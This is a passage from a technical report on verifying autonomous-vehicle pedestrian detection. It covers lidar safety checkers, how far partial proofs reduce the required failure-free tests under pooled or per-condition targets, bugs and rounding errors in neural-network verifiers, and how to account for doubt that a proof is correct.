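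The proof doesn't cover objects narrower than the gap, which widens with distance. *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) gives one setting that rules out objects at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, which includes a car but not a motorcycle. At the same setting, the gap would be about 25 centimetres at the dry stopping distance of 26 metres, 33 at the wet one of 36 metres and 60 at the snowy one of 64 metres. A person crossing the road can be less than 30 centimetres across when seen from the side, so the certificate could rule out such a pedestrian at the dry stopping distance but not at the other two. A smaller gap requires more points, and snowfall leaves fewer to choose from. To be ruled out, an object must also be taller than the space between the scanner's rows, which software can't reduce.

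In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues let the checker interpret the lidar data itself, but with simple geometry. It compares successive points from the ground upward, and a sudden change in slope means the beam has hit an obstacle. The test is the same for a person or a box. They used the sensor's height and beam angles to prove how tall an obstacle must be for the checker to detect it at each distance. The checker brakes if it finds an obstacle that the main software has missed and a collision is possible.

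The guaranteed detection distance determines a maximum safe speed. If *D* is that distance less a safety margin, *a* the deceleration and *L* the computing delay, the limit is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

In the simulation, *D* was about 21 metres for an obstacle as high as the back of a car, and the limit was 17.71 metres per second. That limit assumes strong brakes (7.5 metres per second squared) and a delay of only 0.01 seconds. With the delay and braking in the running example, it would be 13.2 metres per second on a dry road and 8.2 on snow. A taller obstacle, such as a standing adult, would raise these limits because the lidar can detect it from further away.

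The theorem covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who walks into the path. It also requires clear air. Bansal and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that lidar range falls to a tenth of its clear-air value in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. The rule probably overstates the loss because it ignores how much the returning light spreads out, which mainly determines a lidar's range in clear air.

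They also ran the checker on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections and flagged 163. The researchers inspected these by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the checker had split into two boxes, and concluded that the checker had missed no obstacles. The result is encouraging, but the same vehicle is counted again in every frame where it appears, so the scenes provide far fewer than 7,565 independent tests. In the simulator, they made the main software ignore a stationary vehicle in the road. The car with the checker had the same outcomes below the speed limit as a car that braked from the start, but crashed more often above it.

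### What false alarms cost

Neither study of checkers gives a false-alarm rate. Bansal and colleagues report some extra braking with little effect on speed. Their proof doesn't cover the later processing steps that remove false detections. Jackson and colleagues also built a checker for painted lane markings, which rejected correct lanes when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the lines. Their lidar checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock. It also stops the car on a clear road if the main software fails to assemble a good certificate.

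A checker makes so many decisions that even a very low error rate can be too high. Richmond's lidar completes about 20 scans a second, or 72,000 an hour. If the checker wrongly rejected one scan in a million, the car would brake for no reason about once every 14 hours of driving, and the car behind might hit it. The failure target for pedestrian braking doesn't count such events, so a checker that triggers braking too readily could lower the measured failure rate while making the car more dangerous.

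Requiring two rejections in a row before braking would remove most isolated errors, but it would delay braking by 0.05 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 0.75 metres. It would prevent few of the false alarms caused by snowfall, because snow affects consecutive scans.

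## Calculating the tests that remain after a partial proof

If a proof rules out failures on clear days, testers don't need to run clear-day encounters. The number of tests this saves depends on the share of encounters that happen on clear days, and on whether the failure target applies to all encounters together or to each condition separately.

### The remaining-test formula

Write *v* for the weight of the proved region and *pᵤ* for the probability of failure per encounter in the unproved region. The proved region contributes nothing, so the overall failure probability is

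*p* = *v* × 0 + (1 − *v*) × *pᵤ*.

This stays within the target *p\** if *pᵤ* is at most *p\**/(1 − *v*). In the running example *v* is 0.8, so the function may fail in 1 of 2,000 encounters outside clear days, five times the rate that the target allows overall. Putting this limit into the failure-free formula gives

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p\**/(1 − *v*)), or approximately ln(1/α) × (1 − *v*)/*p\**.

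The function then has to pass 5,990 tests without a failure instead of 29,956.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, derive the same result for ordinary programs. In their example, the target is one failure in a billion runs, and meeting it without a proof takes about 3 billion failure-free tests. A proof that covers all but a thousandth of the inputs reduces this to 3 million tests, and one that covers all but a millionth reduces it to 3,000. If the unproved weight is no larger than the target, no tests are necessary, because the program would meet the target even if it failed on every unproved input.

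The 23,966 tests saved in the running example are the ones that would have fallen on clear days in a random sample of encounters. Each percentage point of proved weight saves about 300 tests, whichever condition it comes from, so proofs for night, rain, snow and fog would cover four of the five conditions but save only 20% of the tests, leaving 23,965. Exclusions in a proof reduce the proved weight. If leaving out people who step out too close to the car lowers it to 72%, the function needs 8,387 tests.

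The shorter run is no easier to pass for a function with the same overall failure rate. For example, a function that fails at half the target rate, with all its failures outside clear days, has a 22% chance of passing either the 5,990 tests or the original 29,956.

Testers also need to be able to choose the weather. In a simulator they can request night or fog directly, but a fleet on public roads would meet about 30,000 pedestrians before it had collected 5,990 encounters outside clear days. The proof would reduce the fleet's driving only if the fleet stayed off the road on clear days. Ray and Thakkar's tool avoids this problem by drawing inputs directly from the unproved region. If it drew from all inputs and discarded those outside the region, it would need about 10,000 draws for each useful one when the region had a weight of 1 in 10,000.

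The formula sets the failure rate in the proved region to zero. If leakage could add as much as *b* to the overall failure rate, *p\** − *b* replaces *p\** in the formula. Reserving half the target for leakage would double the number of remaining tests to about 12,000.

### Dividing the tests among several conditions

The 5,990 tests have to cover night, rain, snow and fog. A simulator could draw them at random from the operational profile, which would put about 60% at night and 2.5% in fog. Testers often prefer to fix the number for each condition in advance. If those numbers don't match the profile, testers need to know what a failure-free result shows.

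Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked this out for nuclear protection systems, which have to respond to several kinds of plant incident. Suppose condition *i* has weight *wᵢ*, receives *nᵢ* tests and has a failure probability of *qᵢ*. The chance of passing every test is the product of the terms (1 − *qᵢ*)^*nᵢ*, which is never more than

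e^−(*q₁n₁* + *q₂n₂* + …).

Each product *qᵢnᵢ* is the expected number of failures in that condition. If these numbers add up to more than ln(1/α), about 3 at 95% confidence, the function had less than a 5% chance of passing, so the assessor can rule out that combination. In the remaining combinations, the expected failures total at most 3.

The overall failure probability is the sum of the *wᵢqᵢ*, so each expected failure in condition *i* adds *wᵢ*/*nᵢ* to it. The worst case puts all the expected failures in the condition where this ratio is largest, which gives the bound

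*p* ≤ ln(1/α) × the largest value of *wᵢ*/*nᵢ*.

A proved condition drops out of the calculation because its failure probability is zero. For a given total number of tests, the largest ratio is as small as possible when all the ratios are equal, so testers should allocate tests in proportion to weight:

| Condition | Weight | Tests | Highest failure rate that the overall target allows |
|---|---|---|---|
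| Clear day | 80% | 0 (proved) | – |
| Clear night | 12% | about 3,594 | 0.083%, or 1 in 1,200 |
| Rain | 6% | about 1,797 | 0.17%, or 1 in 600 |
| Snow | 1.5% | about 449 | 0.67%, or 1 in 150 |
| Fog | 0.5% | about 150 | 2%, or 1 in 50 |

If testers instead gave each condition a quarter of the 5,990 tests, night would have too few. The bound would rise to 0.00024, more than twice the target, even though fog would have ten times as many tests as before. Leaving fog out would be worse, because the function could fail in every foggy encounter, and these make up 0.5% of all encounters, or 50 times the target.

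The assessor should use Bishop and Povyakalo's bound rather than calculate a separate bound for each condition and add them up. With the 5% risk split four ways, adding separate bounds would give an overall bound of 0.00059 from the same 5,990 tests, almost six times the target. The sum assumes that all four conditions are at their individual limits at once, but a function that bad would almost certainly have failed at least one test. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound takes this into account.

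A rare condition has few tests, so a small error in its weight can change the bound a lot. If fog were 1% of encounters instead of 0.5%, the bound would double to 0.0002. Bishop and Povyakalo give a more extreme example, in which 3,000 tests support a bound of about 0.001. One class of demand has an expected weight of 0.2% and only six tests. If its true weight is 10.2%, the bound rises to 0.04.

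They recommend extra tests for the rare classes. In their example, adding 300 tests for the rare class, a tenth of the original total, lowers the bound from 0.04 to 0.0022. Adding 300 to every class restores the original bound of 0.001. The same precaution requires few extra tests in the running example. Testing fog at a weight of 1.2%, the upper limit from the log of 1,000 encounters discussed earlier, takes 360 tests instead of 150.

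### What a pooled target allows

The last column of the table shows a weakness of the pooled target, which allows high failure rates in rare conditions. A function that fails in 1 of 50 foggy encounters and never anywhere else meets the target exactly, because on average 50 of every 10,000 encounters are in fog and one of those ends in a failure. A person who crosses the road in fog then faces 200 times the target failure rate. In snow, the rate could be 67 times the target. The function can't be at the limit in several conditions at once, because failures in all conditions count toward the same total.

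The fog tests could also easily miss a moderate weakness. If the function fails in 1 of 200 foggy encounters, which is 50 times the target rate, it still has a 47% chance of passing all 150 tests. The calculation is still correct, because such failures use up only a quarter of the pooled target, but passing the tests doesn't show that the car is good at detecting people in fog.

Under a per-condition target of 1 in 10,000, weights no longer affect the count, and every unproved condition needs 29,956 failure-free tests. Without a proof, the five conditions need about 150,000 tests in total, and a proof for any one of them saves 20%. Under a pooled target, by comparison, a proof for clear day saves 80% and a proof for snow saves only 1.5%.

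Five separate claims at 95% confidence do not give 95% confidence that all five are true. If the function's failure rate is just above the limit in all five conditions, it has a 5% chance of passing in each condition and a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing in at least one. This matters if the developer can keep the conditions that passed and remove the others from the ODD. The assessor can hold the total risk at 5% by allowing each condition 1%, which requires about 46,000 tests per condition at 99% confidence. Ray and Thakkar's tool also divides its accepted risk among regions.

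If approval requires the function to pass in every condition, the assessor doesn't need this correction. A function that misses the target in snow must then pass the snow test to be approved, and its chance of passing is at most 5%, whatever happens in the other conditions.

### Choosing between the two targets

A pooled target suits a regulator who wants to limit the total number of people hit. An injury in snow counts the same as an injury in sunshine, and conditions with more encounters get more tests. The target also fits comparisons with human drivers, since accident statistics per mile usually mix all kinds of weather. But good performance on clear days can offset poor performance in fog, much as the average in Wiesbrock's train example hid the higher risk to dark-skinned people. The result also depends on one operational profile, so it may not hold in a city with more snow.

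A per-condition target protects people in every kind of weather and remains valid if the mix of weather changes. The tests within each condition still have to be representative, because snow tests that are mostly light flurries provide little evidence about performance in a blizzard.

The main drawback of applying an equal limit in every condition is the number of tests, which depends on how engineers divide the conditions. Splitting snow into light and heavy adds 29,956 tests, and testing all 59,049 combinations of ten three-valued attributes would take about 1.8 billion. A developer could also reduce the number by merging snow with rain, so the regulator should fix the conditions before testing starts. If human drivers also fail more often in snow, an equal limit requires a larger improvement over them in snow than on a clear day.

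One compromise is to keep the pooled target and add a looser ceiling for each condition, such as 1 failure in 1,000 encounters. Showing that a condition is below this ceiling takes 2,995 tests. Clear night already has more than that, but rain, snow and fog would each need to be raised to that number:

| Target | Tests without a proof | With clear day proved | With only snow proved |
|---|---|---|---|
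| Pooled, 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,990 (80% saved) | 29,507 (1.5% saved) |
| Pooled, plus a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 for each condition | about 36,500 | about 12,600 (66% saved) | about 33,500 (8% saved) |
| Per condition, 1 in 10,000 | about 149,800 | about 119,800 (20% saved) | about 119,800 (20% saved) |

The compromise requires about 6,600 extra tests and lowers the highest failure rate that could go unnoticed in fog from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000. For most simulators, the extra tests seem worth running.

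### The same idea in software verification

The idea of testing only what a proof leaves open comes from research on ordinary software. Monniaux, in *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, combined random testing with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analysis works backwards from a failure to find a region containing every input that could cause it. The overall failure probability is then the region's weight (the probability that an input falls in it) multiplied by the failure probability inside it, as in the remaining-test formula.

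Each of Monniaux's tests also covers more than one input, because the method draws random values for inputs with known probabilities and takes the worst case over the others. For a small program with five coin flips and one unknown starting value, 10,000 trials gave an upper bound of 0.509 on a probability that is exactly 0.5. The experiments used only toy programs and did not measure how much restricting the tests to a smaller region saves.

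Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, in *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, did measure savings. Their tool runs a program on random inputs and records which path each run takes through the code. It then calculates exactly what share of all inputs follows each of those paths, removes the paths from the pool and samples from the rest. Likely paths tend to come up first, so the tool soon accounts for most of the inputs. These are the times for estimating a program's success probability to within 0.001 at 99% confidence:

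| Program | Exact analysis only | Sampling only | Informed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA software for aborting a crewed launch | 630 s | 317 s | 42 s |
| Small model of Mars rover software | 100 s | Unfinished after 7 hours | 168 s |
| Robot crossing a windy grid | 71 s | 1,859 s | 7 s |
| Sorting seven numbers | 947 s | 307 s | 1,944 s |

In the NASA program, a few paths accounted for more than 99.8% of the inputs, and the tool had dealt with them after the first 100 samples. The sorting program has 5,040 equally likely paths, so removing them one at a time achieved little, and plain sampling was six times faster. The saving also depends on the operational profile. When Filieri and colleagues changed the distribution of one input to the NASA program, the likely paths accounted for a smaller share of the inputs and the analysis needed more rounds, even for a much rougher estimate.

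Other researchers have used a verifier's partial results to guide testing. A verifier that runs out of time usually reports nothing, even if it has proved most of the program. In *Conditional Model Checking*, Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues had the verifier report which part it had proved, so that another tool could check the rest. In *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!*, Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim used such reports to build a smaller program for testing that contains only the parts the verifier had not proved.

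An experiment on seven small programs compared two ways of building the reduced program left to test after a partial proof. The first keeps only the code that can affect an unproved check, and it reduced the total number of generated tests from 131 to 93. The second removes the paths that the verifier has proved, but it can also copy parts of loops, and the total rose to 179. Building the reduced program also took time, and for four of the seven programs, the quickest method overall was to ignore the partial proof and test the whole program.

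*Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, by Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, deals with proofs that rest on unchecked assumptions. In one example, a banking routine adds a deposit to a balance. The analyser proves that the balance never falls, assuming the sum isn't too large for the computer to store. The researchers' tool records this assumption and steers the tests toward deposits that break it. It stops any test in which all the assumptions hold, since the proof already covers that case.

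On 101 routines from C# programs, this produced up to 19.2% fewer tests. For the 72 routines where every version of the method found the same number of useful tests, testing time fell from 210 seconds to 100. These times exclude the analysis, which took an average of 1.9 seconds per routine. At that rate, analysing the 72 routines would take about 137 seconds, more than the 110 seconds saved. The method therefore saves time only if the developer would have run the analysis anyway, as many do to find bugs.

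Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, chooses at each step between running more tests and attempting another proof, based on which it estimates would reduce the remaining uncertainty most for the effort required. In an experiment with a rare failure, DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether the program met its target, while plain sampling couldn't settle the closest decisions even with 200,000 runs. But on 126 programs from a verification competition, DiSE gave the narrower range for 64 and plain sampling for 62. In another experiment, plain sampling was more efficient when the measured event occurred in more than about 1% of runs. Proof helps most when failures are rare and confined to a small part of the inputs.

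### Why perception may save less

These results don't translate directly into savings for a pedestrian detector. Czech et al. and Christakis et al. counted tests that a tool generates to reach different parts of the code. Such tests are not a random sample of real use, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and the percentages saved can't be used in the remaining-test formula.

The other studies do estimate probabilities, but they rely on a structure that perception networks lack. An ordinary program has branches, and most inputs may follow only a few of the paths through them. A typical detection network performs almost the same sequence of calculations for every image. The closest equivalent to a path is the pattern of neurons that are on and off, and there are so many patterns that two camera images will rarely share one. In this respect, a network is more like the sorting program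 than the NASA software.

Proofs about networks also tend to cover very little weight. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the most widely studied property is local robustness, which concerns small changes to a single image. Since each new image needs its own proof, even a million proofs would give a value of *v* close to zero, and the formula would save almost no tests. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the description of the disturbance, rather than the speed of the solver, limits formal methods in driving. A faster verifier could check more images, but *v* would grow only if each proof covered a meaningful share of real encounters.

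Even a much larger proved set would need a known weight, meaning the probability that an input falls within it. Ray and Thakkar can calculate a region's weight exactly because their inputs are independent whole numbers from small ranges. But neighbouring pixels in an image depend on each other, and nobody has a formula for the probability of an image. Counting clear-day encounters shows how often the weather is clear, which doesn't give the probability of the images that the proof covers.

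The calculation is more practical for components with only a few inputs. The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known probability distribution over a network's inputs. It samples inputs to estimate where safe behaviour ends, divides the input space along that boundary and looks for regions that are provably safe or unsafe. The probabilities of these regions give a guaranteed range for the probability that the network behaves safely. This method could suit a braking controller that takes speed and distance as inputs, but not a detector that takes millions of pixel values.

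For large networks, researchers often replace the proof with statistics. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes this shift and notes that the result depends on the quality of the sampling. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines proof and statistics differently from the running example. For an autonomous racing car, the researchers divided its possible states into regions and used 1,000 recorded runs to bound the perception error in each. They then calculated everywhere the car could go if its perception errors stayed within those bounds, so the proof covers the control, but perception still depends entirely on data.

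The closest driving example with a measured gain is the emergency braking system of Vin and colleagues, where guarantees from two sensor makers covered 35% of the simulated situations. By the formula, a proof with that weight should reduce the bound on the failure rate by 35% for the same number of tests. In their experiment, the bound fell from 8.45% to 5.41%, a reduction of 36%. The close match may be partly luck, because the combined analysis also had to allow for brake failures. The proof did not cover the internals of a neural network.

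### When a proof costs less than the tests it replaces

A proof attempt can fail, in which case the developer has paid for it and still has to run all the tests. Let *s* be the chance that it succeeds, *C* the cost of the attempt, *T* the number of tests that a successful proof would replace, *c* the cost of one test and *A* the cost of checking the proof's assumptions. On cost alone, the attempt is worthwhile if

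*s* × (*T* × *c* − *A*) > *C*.

Under a pooled target, *T* is about *v* × ln(1/α)/*p\**. Under a per-condition target, it is about ln(1/α)/*p\** for each condition proved.

Suppose a simulated encounter takes 30 seconds on a graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour. Each test then costs less than 2 cents, and the 23,966 clear-day tests cost about $400. Any realistic proof of a perception system would cost more. Checking the assumptions alone could cost more than $400, since establishing the leakage limit discussed earlier takes about 48,000 recorded encounters.

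The comparison changes if the target is stricter or the tests are more expensive. With a target of 1 in 10 million, the clear-day tests would cost about $400,000. If each encounter used a dummy pedestrian on a test track and cost $500, the original 23,966 encounters would cost about $12 million. Frequent software releases also raise the cost of testing. However, retraining the network invalidates the proof too, so the developer gains only if repeating the proof costs less than repeating the tests.

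AI tools may also make proofs easier to write, as they did for Vin and colleagues' drone, but the developer still needs a specification to prove.

A developer with a limited budget can choose between proofs by using DiSE's rule of comparing gain with cost. Under a pooled target, a proof for clear day replaces 53 times as many tests as a proof for snow. Snow would therefore be the better choice only if its proof cost at most 1/53 as much, which is unlikely because snow is much harder to describe mathematically. Under a per-condition target, the two proofs replace the same number of tests. At the simulator prices above, a proof for snow would save about $7.50 under the pooled target and about $500 under the per-condition one.

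Besides lowering cost, a proof can give a stronger guarantee than testing. Even if a system passes 23,966 clear-day tests without a failure, its failure rate on clear days could still be as high as 1 in 8,000, at 95% confidence. A proof rules out those failures, provided that it is correct and its assumptions hold.

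## Allowing for the chance that the proof is wrong

The remaining-test formula treats the clear-day proof as certain. All 5,990 tests are in other conditions, so they cannot reveal a failure on clear days. But proof tools have bugs, and a correct proof can describe a network or a car that differs from the real one. Proof doubt is the probability that the proof's conclusion is false for the real vehicle for one of these reasons. An assessor can allow for proof doubt with extra tests, some of which must be on clear days if the doubt is above a certain level.

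### How a proof can mislead

Bugs in verifiers are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides problems with known answers. Its 26 small networks were trained to be wrong at a few chosen inputs and right at the inputs around them, so that a search would be unlikely to find the errors. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these inputs must have a bug. Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN (with one of its settings) and NeuralSAT, "proved" the same 10 of the 206 false properties.

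Both tools relied on the same library, which mishandled average pooling, a step that replaces each block of values with its mean. Until its developers fixed the bug, the library always treated the distance from one block to the next as equal to the block's width, which was wrong for these networks. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code.

Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but a car's computer rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Parallel processors can change the order of additions from run to run, so a network's output for the same image can vary slightly.

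In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but give wrong answers when the order or precision of the operations changes. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Somebody would have to plant such a fault deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very little, so it matters mainly when the proof has almost no margin. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how an attacker can search for images where the margin is that small. Fixed-point arithmetic would help, since engineers can bound its rounding error and include the bound in the proof.

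Converting a network for a different computer can also change its answers. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated competition networks into C code. They had counterexamples for 208 properties of the original networks, but for two of these properties, none of the counterexamples caused a failure in the C version. Translation could also introduce new failures.

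The proof may also rest on a false assumption. Assumptions that break only in some encounters, as when a lens is smudged, are counted in the leakage calculation and use up part of the failure target *p\**. Proof doubt is the chance of a mistake that undermines the whole proof, such as a braking model that is wrong for every car, and it uses up part of the accepted risk α.

### How often verifiers are wrong

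Some researchers try to account for rounding by applying general software verifiers to a network's C code. Manino and colleagues gave eight of these tools 912 problems, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and allowed 15 minutes for each. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. Of the 1,018 answers they gave, 225 (22%) were wrong.

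Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but don't lead anyone to approve a bad network. A false "safe" verdict is the dangerous error. Ten of the 265 "safe" verdicts were false, and all ten came from a tool called PeSCo.

An assessor can't simply use 3% as the proof doubt, because error rates vary so much between tools and between versions of the same tool. ESBMC, which the researchers help develop, once gave 295 wrong answers on these problems, mainly because of a faulty algorithm that nobody had noticed until an earlier set of test problems exposed it. The 2024 version gave none. The 2025 version solved more problems but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version gave none but solved only half as many.

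Specialised neural network verifiers reason about exact numbers and can handle much larger networks. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 problems. These counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply it. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 94% chance of being right.

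The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. A counterexample's input must satisfy the problem's conditions exactly, and the organisers run it through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output clearly violates the property, any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still scores, but tools that reported a proof lose no points. Earlier competitions applied a tolerance to the problem itself, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct.

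The organisers can detect a false proof only if the problem has a known answer or another tool finds a counterexample, so the true number of false proofs may be higher than the number detected.

### Certificates that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so the verifier has to record its reasoning in a certificate that another program can check. The two-neuron network from the proof by hand shows how this works. Its output is A + B, and the task is to prove that the output can't reach 1.3. The verifier splits the problem on whether neuron A is on or off, and in each case supposes that the output is at least 1.3:

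- If A is off, the output is 1 − *s*, so the output plus *s* equals 1. But *s* is at least 0, so the output plus *s* would have to be at least 1.3.
- If A is on, the output equals *s*, which is at most 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The certificate lists the cases and, for each one, the inequalities to add and the multiplier for each inequality (here always 1). The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is impossible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The verifier may need a long search to find them, but the checker only has to multiply and add.

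*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced certificates of this kind for the Marabou verifier. The checker rejected 77 individual cases among the certificates for 113 proofs, although the overall conclusions turned out to be right. That checker itself used rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote an exact-arithmetic checker and proved it correct, but it takes more than four times as long.

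*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes a certificate format that several verifiers can produce. Its checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, and the researchers tested it on 400 problems. The checker still relies on a commercial solver to confirm that each case is impossible, so a bug in the solver could make it accept a false proof. *TorchLean* (2026) likewise treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they produce in Lean.

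The competition does not require certificates, though its organisers hope to in the long term. A certificate protects against bugs in the verifier, but not against false assumptions or differences between the verified network and the one in the car.

### Splitting the accepted risk

Suppose the assessor puts the proof doubt at *d*. A bad function can gain approval because the proof is wrong, or because the proof is right and the function passes its tests by luck. The combined chance is at most the sum of the two, so the tests may use only the part of α that remains:

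*n* ≥ ln(α − *d*) / ln(1 − *p\**/(1 − *v*)).

For the running example, with clear day proved, this gives:

| Proof doubt | Risk left for the tests | Tests outside clear day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5,990 |
| 1% | 4% | about 6,440 |
| 2% | 3% | about 7,010 |
| 4% | 1% | about 9,210 |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | about 13,810 |
| 5% | 0 | No number is enough |

A small chance that the proof is wrong adds few tests, but the number of tests needed rises steeply as that chance approaches 5%. At 5%, it uses up all of the accepted risk, and no amount of testing at night or in rain can reduce it.

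This calculation adds two different kinds of probability. The risk left for the tests is an error rate over many test runs, whereas proof doubt is a degree of belief about a single proof, which is either right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues warn that statistical confidence and confidence as belief have "radically different meanings", even though people base decisions on both.

Suppose developers submit 100 functions with clear-day proofs. Four of the proofs are wrong, and those four functions fail too often on clear days but never in other conditions. All four pass the 9,210 tests, because none of the tests takes place on a clear day, so these bad functions have a 100% chance of approval. The 5% limits only the share of all submissions that are both bad and approved, which here is 4 in 100. The assessor should report the two figures separately, as 99% confidence from the tests and 4% doubt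 about the proof, instead of combining them into "95% confidence".

A developer could also reduce the number of tests by arguing that the proof is less likely to be wrong. Lowering that probability from 4% to 2% saves about 2,200 tests, and it is hard to find evidence that would distinguish the two figures.

### Possibly perfect components

The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to use such beliefs in a calculation. They considered a safety system with two channels, one complicated and the other simple enough that it might contain no faults. They call the simple channel "possibly perfect". The chance that both channels fail on a random demand is at most the failure probability of the complicated channel multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

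For example, suppose a car's main software fails to brake for 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and the assessor believes with 90% probability that a small checker is perfect. The combined failure probability is then at most 0.001 × 0.1, which is the target of 0.0001. Multiplying the failure rates of the software and the checker would be unsafe, because both might fail in the same heavy snow. Using the probability that the checker is imperfect avoids this problem, because whether it is perfect doesn't change from one pedestrian to the next. However, the checker and its sensors have to be perfect in all weather, and the lidar checkers described earlier are not.

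In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues doubt that a perfect machine-learning model exists for any real application, because "the failures are too easy to find". The idea is therefore more useful for a small checker or a braking controller than for a perception network.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

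An assessor can also combine a belief in perfection with test results. Let *θ* be the probability, before testing, that the function never fails. A perfect function passes all *n* tests. Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the least favourable alternative, which is a function whose failure rate is just above *p\**. A function with a much higher rate would probably have failed a test, and one with a lower rate would meet the target. By Bayes' theorem, after *n* tests without a failure, the probability that the function meets its target is at least

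*θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p\**)ⁿ).

| *θ* | Tests needed for a 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 51,410 |
| 0.5 | about 29,440 |
| 0.9 | about 7,470 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

These tests cover all conditions in proportion to their weights, and "perfect" means that the function never fails in any condition. A clear-day proof supports only part of the belief that the function is perfect, so the 7,470 tests are not an alternative to the 5,990 that follow from the proof.

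At *θ* = 0.5, the number of tests is almost the same as the 29,956 needed without any prior belief, but the result is a probability that this function meets its target rather than a confidence level.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death. They used the belief that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, instead of the belief that it is perfect. An assessor who is 90% sure of this beforehand needs 69 million miles. One who is 10% sure needs 476 million, so a conservative calculation with a weak prior can require more testing than the classical one.

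The least favourable alternative also depends on the claim, so the assessor has to redo the calculation for each one. Salako and Muhammad point out that an assumption that is cautious for one claim may not be for another. For example, after 7,470 passed tests with *θ* = 0.9, an assessor might ask how likely the function is to get through the next 10,000 encounters without a failure. The least favourable alternative is then a failure rate of about 0.00009, even though that rate meets the target.

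### Where the prior could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating *θ* from the share of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. They would lower the estimate somewhat to allow for doubts about the data.

Such a record would have to be long. If nobody had found a fault in any of 29 comparable systems, an assessor could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 10% of such systems have faults. Supporting a proof doubt of 4% would take 74 systems, and 2% would take 149. Each system would also need enough use for a fault to show up. No such record exists for proved perception networks, so any figure for their proof doubt is largely a judgement.

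An assessor can still justify a lower doubt by citing specific checks: an independent program accepted the certificate, the proof has a margin larger than the rounding error, and the file in the car matches the verified one. These checks don't give the doubt a numerical value, but they show which errors remain possible. If the assessor has already used passed simulation tests to raise *θ*, those tests must not be counted again in *n*.

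### Tests inside the proved region

Clear-day tests can reduce the risk from a wrong proof. If the function meets its limit elsewhere and misses the overall target because of clear days alone, it must fail in more than 1 of 8,000 clear-day encounters (0.0001/0.8). With *m* clear-day tests and *n* tests in other conditions, the accepted risk is enough if

(1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ + *d* × (1 − 1/8,000)ᵐ ≤ 0.05.

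The second term covers the worst case of a wrong proof, because a function that also failed in other conditions would be more likely to fail one of the *n* tests. The total number of tests is smallest when the tests outside clear day use 1 percentage point of the risk and the doubt that remains about the proof uses the other 4. If the doubt starts at 4% or less, the formula requires no clear-day tests. Above that, the numbers are:

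| Proof doubt | Tests outside clear day | Clear-day tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,210 | 1,790 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 9,210 | 7,330 | 16,540 |
| 20% | 9,210 | 12,870 | 22,080 |
| 50% | 9,210 | 20,200 | 29,410 |

A 10% chance that the proof is wrong cuts the saving in tests from 80% to 45%. At a little over 50%, the total reaches 29,956 tests, the number the function would need without a proof, so the proof saves nothing.

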